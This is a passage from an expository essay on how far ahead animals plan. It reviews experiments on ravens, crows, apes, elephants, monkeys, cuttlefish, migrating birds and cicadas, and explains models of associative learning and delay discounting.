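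A study of young children, described in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), provides some support for this objection. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects that had both been rewarded, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem. They would have appeared to plan in an ordinary spoon test, which offers one rewarding object and several useless ones.

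Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested the objection by simulating the ape and raven experiments. The simulated animal stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of doing a particular thing when a particular object is in view, such as picking up a stone. The other, w, is the learned value of an object or situation in itself. After each action, both values move towards the value of whatever came next:

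Δv = α (u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of what came next, which is 6 for the large food reward and 0 for a stone or a box, and w′ is its learned value. The learning rate α is 0.2, so each experience closes a fifth of the gap. Leaving out a small cost that Lind attaches to each action, a raven learning to use the stone would go through these steps:

1. It picks up the stone, puts it in the box and gets food. The box's learned value rises from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The stone's value is still 0, because the box was worth nothing when the raven reached it.
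2. It picks up the stone again and reaches the box, which is now worth 1.2. The stone's value rises to 0.24, although food never follows directly from picking it up. The second meal raises the box to 2.16.
3. On the third round the stone rises to about 0.62 and the box to about 2.93. With enough practice, both approach 6. The value of picking up the stone, v, rises with them.
4. The raven handles the other objects and gets nothing, so the value of picking them up falls.
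5. At the tray, the raven chooses each object with a probability proportional to e to the power of v. If picking up the stone is worth 4 and picking up each of three other objects is worth 0, it takes the stone about 95% of the time.

Psychologists call the process in the second step conditioned reinforcement. The same process makes a click rewarding to a rabbit that has often heard one just before food. The simulated raven's values are long-term memories, so it will choose the stone whether the box returns in 15 minutes or 17 hours, even though it has no expectation about the next morning.

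Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each procedure, and they reproduced the main patterns. They chose the right object well above chance. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes because the ravens' procedure included more training and a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. The simulated ravens also passed up the small food reward, which had a value of only 2. When Lind removed the second equation, the simulated animals failed, because an object could then gain value only if food came immediately after it.

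The model also weakens both of Kabadayi and Osvath's arguments. The ravens were trained before their first test trials, so the stone already had value to them and the other objects did not. In the experiment without a delay, taking the stone brought a reward immediately, which would raise its value faster. The simulated ravens, like the real ones, chose it nearly every time.

The simulations matched the real results only approximately. The simulated ravens did worse than the real ones in the stone task, and Lind had to guess how much the real birds had learned about the useless objects. The largest mismatch was in Mulcahy and Call's control, where the real apes brought the tool less often than the simulated ones. Lind suggests that the long gap between picking up the tool and finding food made the connection hard to learn. His simulations support his limited conclusion that no one can rule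 out associative learning as a full explanation of the two studies.

Osvath and Kabadayi had replied to Redshaw's team earlier in 2018. According to Lind, they defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal cannot currently perceive, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. But Lind's simulated ravens, which cannot imagine anything, also meet this definition. Their behavior can be called planning, but planning in this sense is not evidence of how far ahead an animal represents the future.

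### Crows that choose between useful tools

A better test would offer several tools that have all led to food, and make a different one useful each time. Boeckle's team ran such a test with New Caledonian crows, after registering the design in advance. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study, and Clayton, who had argued that jays plan.

The crows first learned to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform in a box, and a hook to operate a food dispenser. They then learned the order of events using the tube alone. A crow saw the tube with food in it for a minute, then moved to the next compartment, where it could no longer see the tube. Five minutes later it could choose one item from a tray holding a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the tube. Sometimes the tube held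 meat and the tray held a bit of apple, which crows like less, so the stick was the best choice. When the foods were swapped, the crow did best to eat the meat from the tray.

In the test, the crow saw either the platform box or the dispenser instead of the tube. The tool it needed alternated between the stone and the hook, with five trials for each. It had never used either tool in this sequence of events. If it had chosen based on recent rewards, it would have taken the stick.

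Nine crows started training and four reached the test. One chose correctly nine times out of ten, two seven times and one three times. Choosing at random among the five items would give two correct choices on average. A crow that took the stone every time would have been right five times, so the two scores of seven are less impressive than they appear, but the score of nine is hard to explain this way.

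Lind's model could not produce such a score as it stands, because its choices depend only on what is in front of the animal, and the tray looks the same whether the crow will need the stone or the hook. So the crows must have retained some information about the apparatus for five minutes. They need not have expected to return to it, though. Each apparatus had been paired with one tool during training, so seeing the platform box might make a crow favour stones for a while without any thought of what comes next.

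Boeckle and colleagues admit that they cannot completely rule out associative learning. They suggest a control in which the experimenter removes or destroys the apparatus while the crow watches, before offering the crow the tray. A crow that was planning should then take the apple, while one that merely linked the apparatus with the stone should still take the stone.

Even a crow that expects to return may not know when. Latham, Miller and Pedersen (2024), in *Mental time travel in animals*, distinguish representing an event as future from representing how long until it happens. They think the crows' choices may need only the first. If so, a crow in this experiment might represent the box as still to come without representing the ten-minute wait.

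### Preparing for two outcomes at once

People also prepare for events that may or may not happen. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) tested this with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a reward in at the top, and it can come out of either opening at the bottom. The obvious way to be sure of catching it is to put a hand under each. According to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025), four-year-old children did this immediately and kept doing it. Two-year-olds and great apes covered one opening and tried to guess the right one.

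The outcome in this task is only a second or two away, whereas bonobos and orangutans can keep a tool for 14 hours. How far ahead an animal plans therefore seems to reveal little about how well it copes with uncertainty. Later experiments complicate this conclusion, and Hope and colleagues describe the evidence from apes and other primates as mixed. In one of these experiments, by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, a person might steal either of a chimpanzee's two pieces of food. Chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when they could not tell which one the person would try to take.

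Hope's team gave the forked tube to 12 Asian elephants in Thailand. An elephant can cover both openings by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest under the other. Each elephant had about 180 trials on its own and at least as many with a partner. Eight elephants covered both openings at least once, but only a female called Nammei did it at all consistently, and she first did so after 205 trials. From then on she covered both in 46% of her solo trials and got the food in 61.5%, compared with the 50% an elephant would get by always covering the same opening.

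Nammei took so long to find the solution that she probably learned it by trial and error. The elephants did somewhat better in pairs, getting the food in 60% of trials overall, and the best pair got it in 74%. They could do this without planning together, because an elephant may just use whichever opening its partner has left free.

An elephant that can get half the food by holding its trunk still may also have little reason to try anything harder. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) describes a cautionary case from research on gibbons. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly shaped for picking things up off the ground. They did badly at pulling in food with a stick that lay on the ground, and seemed not to understand the task, but they did as well as other apes when the objects were at shoulder height. Perhaps elephants too would do better on a test designed around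 what a trunk does easily.

### Planning outside the laboratory

Wild chimpanzees carry tools to where they need them. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023) analysed a year of footage from cameras at termite nests in the Republic of Congo. At nests above ground, a chimpanzee pushes a flexible plant stem into an exit hole and pulls out the termites that cling to it. At underground nests, it first has to make a tunnel with a stout stick. Chimpanzees usually make the fragile stem tools from one or two particular plants. The sticks last for weeks, and chimpanzees leave them at the nests.

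The tools the chimpanzees carried fitted these differences well. They arrived with 190 of the 239 fishing stems whose origin the researchers could establish, but usually picked up a puncturing stick at the nest. They never brought a puncturing stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been useless. Seven times, they brought both a stick and a stem to an underground nest. They never carried the small twigs they use to clear exit holes, since any twig nearby will do. Musgrave and colleagues infer that the chimpanzees had a particular kind of nest in mind before they got there.

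The chimpanzees may still have been planning only a very short time ahead. The cameras usually missed the start of the journey, so a chimpanzee might have seen the nest before it picked a stem. An earlier survey found suitable plants an average of about six metres from the nests, a few seconds' walk. The researchers class this behaviour as, at a minimum, planning for a current need such as hunger.

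The way wild chimpanzees plan for breakfast is better evidence that they act far ahead. Karline Janmaat and colleagues (2014) followed five females in a West African rainforest for 275 days when fruit was scarce. Figs disappear quickly because many animals eat them. The females left their sleeping nests earlier, often before sunrise, when they were going to eat figs or similar fruit, particularly if the tree was far away. They also tended to sleep in the direction of the next day's figs. If they chose where to sleep with the figs in mind, they were acting about 12 hours ahead. But no one moved or removed the fruit to see how they would adjust, so we don't know how far ahead they can correct their plans.

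The most famous case is Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo who collected stones on calm mornings before the zoo opened and threw them at visitors hours later. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, report that he later began hiding stones under heaps of hay near the visitors' area so that he could throw them before the crowd backed away. Collecting stones could be a habit that the crowd's reactions had rewarded. The first heap of hay is harder to explain as a rewarded habit because he had never used one before. Osvath and Karvonen suggest that he may have recombined memories to imagine a new event. But this evidence comes from one chimpanzee, and nobody controlled what he had learned over the years.

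### How far ahead, and with how large a brain

The longest delays that the species have managed in experiments are as follows:

| Species | Longest delay between taking and using the object | Could a learned liking for the object explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 17 hours | Yes |
| Bonobo and orangutan | 14 hours | Yes, though it fits the apes' control test poorly |
| Chimpanzee | 70 minutes | Less easily, if the object was new |
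| New Caledonian crow | 10 minutes | No, unless the crow also linked each apparatus with its tool |

These delays are upper limits on the represented reach that each experiment demonstrates. If the ravens saved the stone just because they liked stones, saving it had a functional reach of 17 hours, but the experiment is no evidence of any represented reach. The experiments with the longest delays are the easiest to explain without foresight, and the best-designed experiment used the shortest delay. The experimenters chose how long the animals waited, so the delays can't be used to rank the species, and the three-hour difference between ravens and orangutans doesn't show that ravens plan further ahead.

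The experiments do show that ravens match great apes on much the same tasks. Kabadayi and Osvath report that their ravens did at least as well as apes with tools and better at bartering. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. If brain size is a good proxy for intelligence, the results count against the claim that intelligence scales with planning horizon. The results could equally mean that brain size is a bad proxy when comparing birds with mammals.

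Kabadayi's doctoral thesis, *Planning and inhibition in corvids* (2017), favours the second explanation, because ravens, crows and jackdaws also equalled great apes on a task that does not involve the future. In this task, the animal has to reach around a transparent barrier to get food instead of grabbing straight at it. Corvids have densely packed neurons, and Kabadayi suggests that the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain roughly equivalent to the mammalian cortex, may predict performance better than brain size does. Parrots also have many of these neurons, but they did significantly worse than corvids on the barrier task, partly because they kept exploring the barrier with their bodies.

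## Waiting for a larger reward: monkeys, apes and cuttlefish

Researchers decided how long each animal had to wait in the tool-saving experiments, but in another kind of experiment the delay depends on the animal's choices. The experimenter offers it a little food now or more food later, and lengthens the delay until it stops choosing the larger amount. The delay at that point, measured in seconds, makes it easy to compare species. Most animals seem extremely impatient. *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience* (Rosati, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) reports that many birds, rodents and monkeys wait less than a minute, and often only a few seconds, whereas people will frequently wait weeks or months for money.

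It isn't clear that the time an animal will wait for a larger reward measures how far ahead it can look. Researchers often treat a longer wait as a sign of greater intelligence, because the animal seems to need to plan further ahead and resist temptation for longer. If that is right, waiting times would be an ideal test of the claim that intelligence increases with the reach of an agent's goals.

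### The discounting formula

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. The standard formula for it is

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the reward's current value to the animal, A is its amount, D is the delay before it arrives, and k is the discount rate, or how steeply the value falls with delay. If k is 0.1 per second, ten pellets are worth ten if they arrive immediately, five if they arrive in 10 seconds and two and a half if they arrive in 30 seconds. A reward delayed by 1/k is worth half as much as an immediate one.

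The psychologist James Mazur proposed this formula in 1987. According to Stevens (2017), an earlier formula divided the amount by the delay, which made any immediate reward infinitely valuable. Adding the 1 solved that problem.

The formula also explains a common inconsistency in people. Rosati and her co-authors note that people typically prefer 10 dollars now to 11 dollars tomorrow, but 11 dollars in 31 days to 10 dollars in 30. Under the formula, the extra day matters much less when both rewards are distant. If k is 0.2 per day, 11 dollars tomorrow is worth 11/1.2, or about 9.17 dollars, which is less than 10. But 10 dollars in 30 days is worth 10/7, or about 1.43 dollars, while 11 dollars in 31 days is worth 11/7.2, or about 1.53.

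### Tamarins and marmosets

Cotton-top tamarins and common marmosets are small South American monkeys with similar bodies, brains and family lives. Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The Ecology and Evolution of Patience in Two New World Monkeys*, let six tamarins and five marmosets choose between two tools. Pulling one brought two food pellets at once, and pulling the other brought six after a delay. The delay started at zero and increased by one second in the next session if a monkey preferred the six pellets, or decreased by one second if it preferred the two. This continued until the monkey chose both tools about equally often.

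At that point the two options have the same value, which gives k:

2 = 6 / (1 + kD), so 1 + kD = 3 and k = 2/D

The tamarins reached this point at an average delay of 7.9 seconds and the marmosets at 14.4. So k is 2/7.9, or about 0.25 per second, for tamarins and 2/14.4, or about 0.14, for marmosets. At these rates, food loses half its value in about 4 seconds for a tamarin and about 7 for a marmoset. The most patient tamarin waited 9.8 seconds, slightly less than the least patient marmoset, which waited 10.

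Brain size doesn't explain the difference. A marmoset's brain weighs 7.6 grams and a tamarin's 10, and the two are almost the same size relative to body weight. Stevens and his co-authors suggest diet instead. Marmosets spend about 70% of their feeding time on gum, which they get by gouging bark and waiting for the gum to flow. A close relative of the cotton-top tamarin spends only 14% of its feeding time on gum. Tamarins eat more insects, which get away if the monkey hesitates. The monkeys in the experiment were born in captivity and had never had to find food this way, so any effect of diet probably came from natural selection rather than practice.

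This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two species can't separate the effect of diet from the effects of their other differences. The researchers also couldn't rule out that marmosets value six pellets more than three times as much as two, which would make them wait longer without being more patient.

The tamarins may not have been discounting the future. An animal that wants to eat as fast as possible should compare pellets per second, counting both the delay and the time spent eating. A marmoset needs about 8.4 seconds to get and eat two pellets, and 18.5 seconds just to eat six. Six pellets therefore give the same rate as two when they arrive after about 6.6 seconds. The marmosets waited more than twice that long. For tamarins, which eat more slowly, the researchers calculated a break-even delay of 8.6 seconds, close to the 7.9 seconds they waited. A tamarin that refused to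 wait 12 seconds was roughly maximising its rate of eating, if the calculation leaves out the pause before its next choice.

### Distance reverses the order

The same laboratory then tested how far the monkeys would travel. In *Will Travel for Food*, Stevens, Rosati and colleagues (2005) offered four monkeys of each species a choice between a small reward 35 centimetres from the start of an enclosure and a reward three times as large, placed 35 to 245 centimetres away. If distance mattered only because it takes time to cover, the marmosets should have been more willing to travel.

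The marmosets chose the larger reward less often when it was 210 or 245 centimetres away than when it was close, while the tamarins chose it about equally often at every distance. The tamarins also ran faster, but even the marmosets' journeys took much less time than they had been willing to wait in the earlier experiment. A formula combining the marmosets' discount rate with their running times predicted that they would always go for the larger reward. Something other than time put the marmosets off, perhaps the effort of travelling or the risk of predators.

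This result also fits how the two species feed. Tamarins search for scattered insects over territories of 7.8 to 10 hectares and travel about 1,700 metres a day. Marmosets stay close to their gum trees, in territories of 0.5 to 5 hectares, and travel about 700 metres a day.

Pezzulo and Levin accept that reach in time and reach in space need not increase together. Of these two monkeys, the species that reaches further in time reaches less far in space, and neither ranking follows from a difference in general intelligence. The distances are also far too short to be limits on what the animals can do, since a marmoset that won't cross 245 centimetres for four extra pellets walks hundreds of metres on an ordinary day. *Steep Spatial Discounting by Free-Ranging Rhesus Macaques*, a paper from Dartmouth, reports that macaques were reluctant to go to the further of two trays of apple slices only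 a few metres apart, though the experimenters' presence may have unsettled them.

### Chimpanzees, bonobos and people

Rosati's team gave five bonobos and five chimpanzees a choice between two grape halves now and six later, much like the choice given to the tamarins and marmosets. On average, the bonobos were indifferent between the two options at a delay of 74.4 seconds, and the chimpanzees at 122.6 seconds. The larger reward is again three times the smaller, so k is again 2/D.

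| Species and reward | Delay at which the two options are equal | k | Delay that halves the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-top tamarin, food | 7.9 seconds | 0.25 per second | 4 seconds |
| Common marmoset, food | 14.4 seconds | 0.14 per second | 7 seconds |
| Bonobo, food | 74.4 seconds | 0.027 per second | 37 seconds |
| Chimpanzee, food | 122.6 seconds | 0.016 per second | 61 seconds |
| Human, hypothetical money | 172 days | 0.0116 per day | 86 days |

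The table is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks. In it, apes wait longer than small monkeys, and humans wait about 120,000 times as long as chimpanzees, but the human figure comes from a questionnaire. People answered questions such as whether they would prefer 31 dollars today or 59 dollars in 150 days, without having to sit and wait.

When people did have to wait for food, they were less patient than chimpanzees. Researchers offered 19 chimpanzees and 40 adults from Harvard and a research institute in Leipzig a choice between two pieces of food and six. The people could choose raisins, peanuts, M&M's, crackers or popcorn. When both amounts were available immediately, people took the larger one 77.5% of the time and chimpanzees 88.9%. When the larger amount came only after two minutes, people chose it 19.2% of the time, and chimpanzees in their first session chose it 71.7% of the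 time.

The people might have cared less about a few extra raisins than the chimpanzees did about grapes. The control condition suggests that they wanted the larger amount, though perhaps not enough to wait two minutes for it. In a third experiment, another 20 people chose between 20 cents now and 60 cents after two minutes, and waited in 56.7% of trials. Eight of the 20 waited every time, which nobody had done for food.

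The same species can therefore appear to have a horizon of less than two minutes or nearly half a year, depending on what it is waiting for and how. Part of the difference comes from what else a person can do in the meantime. *The Costs of Delay* (Paglieri, 2013) distinguishes waiting from postponing. Someone who sits at a table for two minutes gives up those two minutes, whereas someone who agrees to receive money in 150 days can get on with life until then. Animals in these experiments nearly always have to wait rather than postpone.

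The difference between the two apes may also have more to do with habitat than intelligence. Chimpanzees live where fruit comes in small, unpredictable patches, and bonobos live in richer forests. Chimpanzees may therefore be more willing to put up with waiting, and with other difficulties, to get food. A later experiment, in *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, again found chimpanzees more patient, but by a smaller margin. They waited two minutes in 54.5% of trials, and bonobos did so in 47.3%.

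### Cuttlefish that turn away from the prawn

Cuttlefish are molluscs, related to squid, and live less than two years on average. Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues (2021) tested six of them in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*. Each cuttlefish saw a piece of king prawn in one chamber and a live grass shrimp, which cuttlefish like better, in another. It could eat the prawn immediately, or leave it alone until the shrimp's chamber opened. The delay began at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10. All six waited for the shrimp, and their longest waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds.

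Schnell's team then gave the same cuttlefish a reversal-learning test, in which a reward was linked first to one of two markers, dark grey or white, and then to the other. The cuttlefish that had waited longer learned both associations faster, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*. A similar link exists across individual chimpanzees.

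This is closer to what Levin's claim predicts than the comparisons between species are, because it measures waiting and learning separately in the same animals. But six animals are very few for a correlation, and the two tasks may not be entirely separate. An animal has reason to wait only if it has learned that the shrimp will eventually become available, so a fast learner might wait longer just because it understood the procedure better.

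The University of Cambridge compares the longest cuttlefish waits with those of chimpanzees, but the cuttlefish figure of 130 seconds comes from a different kind of task than the one Rosati gave apes. The review *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* distinguishes delay choice, in which an animal picks one option or the other, from delay maintenance, in which it has to stick to its decision while the immediate reward is still there. Rosati's apes faced a delay choice. Once an ape had chosen, the experimenter took the other option away, so the ape no longer had to resist it. The cuttlefish task required delay maintenance, because the animals could eat the prawn at any moment. They often turned their bodies away from it, as if to distract themselves.

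An animal could fail at delay maintenance because it can't control itself, even if it values the later food highly. It could fail at delay choice because it values the later food too little or misjudges the delay. The 130 seconds is also the longest wait by any of the six cuttlefish, whereas the chimpanzees' 122.6 seconds is an average point of indifference, so the two figures don't show that cuttlefish are as patient as chimpanzees.

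Schnell's team suggests that cuttlefish can wait because of how they avoid predators. They spend long periods camouflaged on the seabed and come out only briefly to feed, so they may benefit from holding out for good prey. As with the marmosets, the proposed cause is the animal's way of life rather than greater general intelligence.

### Impatient choices that look ahead

The usual test may also make animals seem less patient than they are. Stephens and Anderson (2001) gave blue jays the same kind of choice in two forms. In one, the bird chose between a small, early reward and a large, late one. In the other, it found a little food in a patch and could then stay for more or leave for a new patch. The jays chose the delayed food more often in the patch version.

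A short-sighted rule could produce both results. Suppose a jay can have two pieces of food after 5 seconds or four after 15, and then must wait a minute before the next choice. Always choosing four brings four pieces every 75 seconds, while always choosing two brings two every 65, so waiting is much better in the long run. But a jay that considers only the time to the next food will take the two, because two pieces in 5 seconds is a faster rate than four in 15.

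Suppose the same jay finds two pieces of food in a patch after 5 seconds. It can stay another 10 seconds for two more, or spend a minute travelling to a new patch and another 5 seconds finding the first two pieces there. Under the same rule, the jay compares 2 pieces in 10 seconds with 2 in 65. It stays and gets all four, as a jay that looked further ahead would. If most choices in the wild are like this, there would have been little selection against the short-sighted rule.

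Stephens and Anderson proposed that jays use one such rule in both situations. *Choice and context* describes later experiments with blue jays that did not support this, so it isn't clear why framing affects how patient the birds seem.

Monkeys' patience also depends on the task. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, switched four rhesus monkeys between a standard waiting test and a computer foraging game in which they chose when to leave a patch. The monkeys were more patient in the game. Equations for optimal foraging, which had no adjustable parameters, fitted their choices in the game well, while the discount rate k from the standard test fitted them poorly. On days when a monkey was more patient than usual on one task, it was no more likely to be patient on the other. If k measured a general attitude to the future, it should have applied to both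 tasks.

One reason may be how experimenters space the trials. *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting* (Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden, 2013) explains that an animal might choose the small reward just to reach the next trial sooner. To prevent this, experimenters usually add a pause after the reward and make it longer when the animal chooses the small one. For example, a monkey might get one drop of juice after 1 second, then a 9-second pause, or three drops after 6 seconds, then a 4-second pause. Both trials last 10 seconds, so three drops is the better choice.

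This works only if the monkey takes the pause into account. If it ignores the pause, it compares one drop per second with half a drop per second and chooses the single drop. It would then look impatient even if it wanted as much juice as possible and did not discount the future. The review *Time discounting and time preference in animals* argues that animals don't fully account for these pauses, perhaps because they find them hard to learn about. It concludes that the usual tests may therefore greatly exaggerate discounting. Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) found that monkeys discounted less when they had more explicit information.

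*Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports another result that steep discounting can't explain. Monkeys preferred sequences of rewards that got larger over sequences that got smaller. If a delay of a few seconds halved a reward's value to them, they should have wanted the largest reward first. The same monkeys discounted delayed rewards normally in the standard test.

However, the pauses don't explain all discounting. Kane and colleagues (2019) studied rats in patches where the food gradually ran out. Like many other animals, the rats stayed in a patch when they would have done better to move on. They did respond to the length of the pause after a reward, and a model with discounting explained their behaviour best. So rats at least seem to favour immediate food even in a task that resembles foraging.

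An animal might refuse to wait because it expects waiting to go badly, rather than because it lacks foresight. A predator or rival may interrupt it, and it can't look for food elsewhere while it waits. *When is it adaptive to be patient?* argues that the best way to discount future rewards depends on such circumstances, and that wild animals rarely face anything like the laboratory choice.

### What a waiting time can show

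When two species differ on the same task, as tamarins and marmosets do, the difference still needs an explanation. If a marmoset chooses to wait 14 seconds for six pellets, its choice has a functional reach of 14 seconds. The monkeys changed their choices when the experimenters changed the delay, so their corrective reach was about as long.

The experiment provides much less evidence about how far ahead the monkeys represented the future. A transparent cover blocked access to the pellets but left the pellets in view, and the monkeys had pulled both tools many times. A tool that had often led to six pellets could have become attractive without the monkey expecting anything, as stones did for Lind's simulated ravens. In this respect, waiting is weaker evidence of foresight than saving a tool for a problem that is out of sight.

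An animal's refusal to wait doesn't set an upper limit on how far ahead it can plan. A person who won't wait two minutes for raisins can still save for a pension, and a jay may behave differently with food it is hiding. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, Thom and Clayton (2014) let scrub-jays cache food in trays that the birds got back after 1, 25 or 49 hours. If the jays had discounted as steeply as marmosets do, food in the one-hour tray would have been worth about 25 times as much to them as food in the 25-hour tray, but they cached about equally in all three. Either the jays discounted hidden food much less steeply than that or they had not learned which tray would come back first.

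## Migrating birds, hibernators and periodical cicadas

Garden warblers that hatch in Germany fly to Africa in their first autumn, at night and without their parents. Periodical cicadas, insects of the eastern United States, spend 17 years underground sucking sap from tree roots, and then all the cicadas in a neighbourhood come up within a few days. The functional reach of the warblers' behaviour is thousands of kilometres and that of the cicadas' is 17 years, compared with 17 hours for the ravens that saved stones.

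Migrating birds, hibernators and periodical cicadas don't need to know anything about the outcome of their behavior. Biologists can explain much of what these animals do with inherited clocks, counts and compass directions.

### A clock that runs for a year

Golden-mantled ground squirrels, which live in the mountains of western North America, fatten in late summer and hibernate until spring. To test whether shortening days or falling temperatures trigger this each year, the physiologist Eric Pengelley and his colleagues kept squirrels in rooms with a constant temperature and 12 hours of light every day. The squirrels went on fattening, hibernating and waking, on a cycle slightly shorter than 12 months, so they gradually fell out of step with the seasons outside. If they had been responding to a seasonal cue that the experimenters had missed, they would have stayed in step, so they must have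 an internal yearly clock.

The ornithologist Eberhard Gwinner found similar clocks in warblers. Under a constant day length, his caged birds still moulted about once a year. They also had periods of hopping and fluttering at night, as caged migrants do when they would otherwise be travelling.

In the wild, the changing length of the day keeps the clock matched to the real year, and it can also make up for late hatching. *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* (Chernetsov and Utvenko, 2025) describes an experiment in which young stonechats grew up under the shorter days that a late-hatched chick would experience. These birds developed faster, and their autumn restlessness began 0.9 days earlier for each day of delay.

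Pengelley's squirrels fattened although no winter was coming. In the wild, the fat keeps a squirrel alive months later, so fattening has a functional reach of months. But the squirrel's internal clock triggers fattening whether or not the squirrel will need the fat.

### Counting the years of a tree

A cicada could come up after 17 years because it has a very accurate internal timer, or because it counts something that happens once a year. Karban, Black and Weinbaum (2000) tested this in *How 17-year cicadas keep track of time* by changing the seasonal cycles of the trees that young cicadas (nymphs) were feeding on. According to Discover's *Tree-Sucking Clock-Watchers*, Karban moved 15-year-old nymphs to the roots of peach trees that he had induced to blossom twice a year. Nymphs with a timer would still have needed two more years, while nymphs that counted blossomings would have reached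 17 within a year. The cicadas came up a year early, as expected if they were counting blossomings.

Periodical cicada nymphs probably count years by the burst of sugars and proteins that passes through a tree's roots each spring as the tree prepares to flower. How they keep count is still unknown. Scientific American reports that cicadas that emerge in the wrong year are usually off by one year or by four. One missed or extra cycle would explain an error of one year, but an error of four suggests that nymphs do more than add up the cycles one by one.

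Cicadas benefit from emerging together because predators cannot eat so many at once. Karban's cicadas lost that benefit, since the rest of their generation was still underground. He had disturbed the process that normally synchronizes them, and they did nothing to compensate. A nymph on a root has no obvious way to detect that the cues from its tree are wrong. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think cicadas have a corrective reach of anything like 17 years.

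### An inherited direction

Young birds that migrate without experienced companions seem to follow a simple programme. As Chernetsov and Utvenko describe it, the birds start at a certain age, fly in one compass direction for a certain number of days, then fly in another for another number of days. Biologists call this the clock-and-compass concept.

Suppose a bird flies 100 kilometres a night, southwest for 30 nights and then southeast for 30. On a flat map, it ends up about 4,240 kilometres due south of where it started. It doesn't need a map or any information about Africa. But if a storm carries it 500 kilometres east on the first night, the same programme will leave it 500 kilometres too far east.

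Gwinner and Wolfgang Wiltschko found such a sequence in hand-reared garden warblers. They tested the birds in circular cages during the autumn, and the birds' preferred direction changed in the same order as in wild garden warblers, though the captive birds had not travelled.

Peter Berthold and Andreas Helbig showed by crossing blackcaps that the programme is at least partly genetic. Blackcaps from western Germany migrate southwest, and those from eastern Austria migrate southeast. Hand-raised offspring of the two populations preferred a direction in between. In other crosses, the offspring stayed restless for an intermediate number of nights, which corresponds to how far they would have flown. But in Sweden, where a southwest-migrating and a southeast-migrating subspecies of willow warbler interbreed, the hybrids take one parental direction or the other. Which one they take depends mainly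 on two regions of the genome, one of which suppresses the effect of the other.

Insects also inherit directions, and holding a direction requires a mechanism of its own. Monarch butterflies that hatch in the northern United States and Canada in late summer fly to central Mexico for the winter. They start back in spring, but the return takes several generations, so neither the next butterflies to fly south nor their parents have made the journey before. No individual makes the whole round trip, so it cannot be any one butterfly's goal.

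Monarchs steer mainly by the sun. According to the review *The diversity of lepidopteran spatial orientation strategies*, a butterfly that kept a fixed angle to the sun would fly in a curve, because the sun moves across the sky. To go southwest, it has to keep the sun roughly 90 degrees to its left at mid-morning, 45 degrees to its left at noon and straight ahead at mid-afternoon. The butterfly's internal clock adjusts the angle.

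Bogong moths do something similar at night. Each spring, billions of them fly up to 1,000 kilometres across southeast Australia to a few cool mountain caves they have never visited, where they stay dormant for three or four months. Dreyer, Adden and colleagues (2025), in *Bogong moths use a stellar compass for long-distance navigation at night*, tethered migrating moths in a flight simulator, cancelled the Earth's magnetic field and projected the night sky above them. In spring, 70 moths headed on average slightly east of south, and in autumn 54 headed north-northwest. Rotating the sky by 180 degrees made the moths fly in almost exactly the opposite directions, and scattering the stars at random left them with no common direction. In a separate outdoor test under heavy cloud, 44 moths still headed north in autumn, presumably using the magnetic field.

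Bogong moths can therefore lose one compass and keep their heading with the other. This corrects only the direction they are flying at that moment. Dreyer's team did not move any moths to an unfamiliar place, so the experiments don't show whether a moth blown off course could still find the caves.

The blackcap crosses also don't show whether a bird inherits a direction or a destination. A hybrid might fly in an intermediate direction if it inherited genes for either two directions or two destinations. To tell which, an experimenter has to move the bird and see whether it changes its heading.

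### The starlings that Perdeck moved

In the autumns of 1948 to 1957, the Dutch ornithologist Albert Perdeck and his helpers caught 11,247 starlings migrating through the dunes near The Hague. Of these, 7,460 were young birds on their first migration and 3,787 were adults that had migrated before. Perdeck's team ringed the birds, flew them about 600 kilometres south-southeast to Switzerland and released them there. Starlings passing The Hague usually winter to the west and southwest, in places such as northwestern France and southern England.

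The results differed with age (Perdeck, 1958, *Two Types of Orientation in Migrating Starlings*). The young birds kept flying in roughly the direction that would have been right from The Hague, parallel to the normal course, and reached southern France and Spain, far from the usual wintering area. The adults turned northwest toward the usual wintering area.

Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the original records in *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*. Researchers learn where a ringed bird went only if somebody finds it and reports the ring, and relatively few people did. The average direction of the young birds, from 64 reports, was 237 degrees, roughly west-southwest. The adults reported in autumn had also gone southwest. Only the 12 adults reported in winter had gone west-northwest, at an average of 293 degrees.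 Adults seem to have taken up to several weeks to change course. The re-analysis was followed by a *Correction* (2025), so the exact angles deserve some caution, but the contrast between young and adult birds was already clear in Perdeck's own results.

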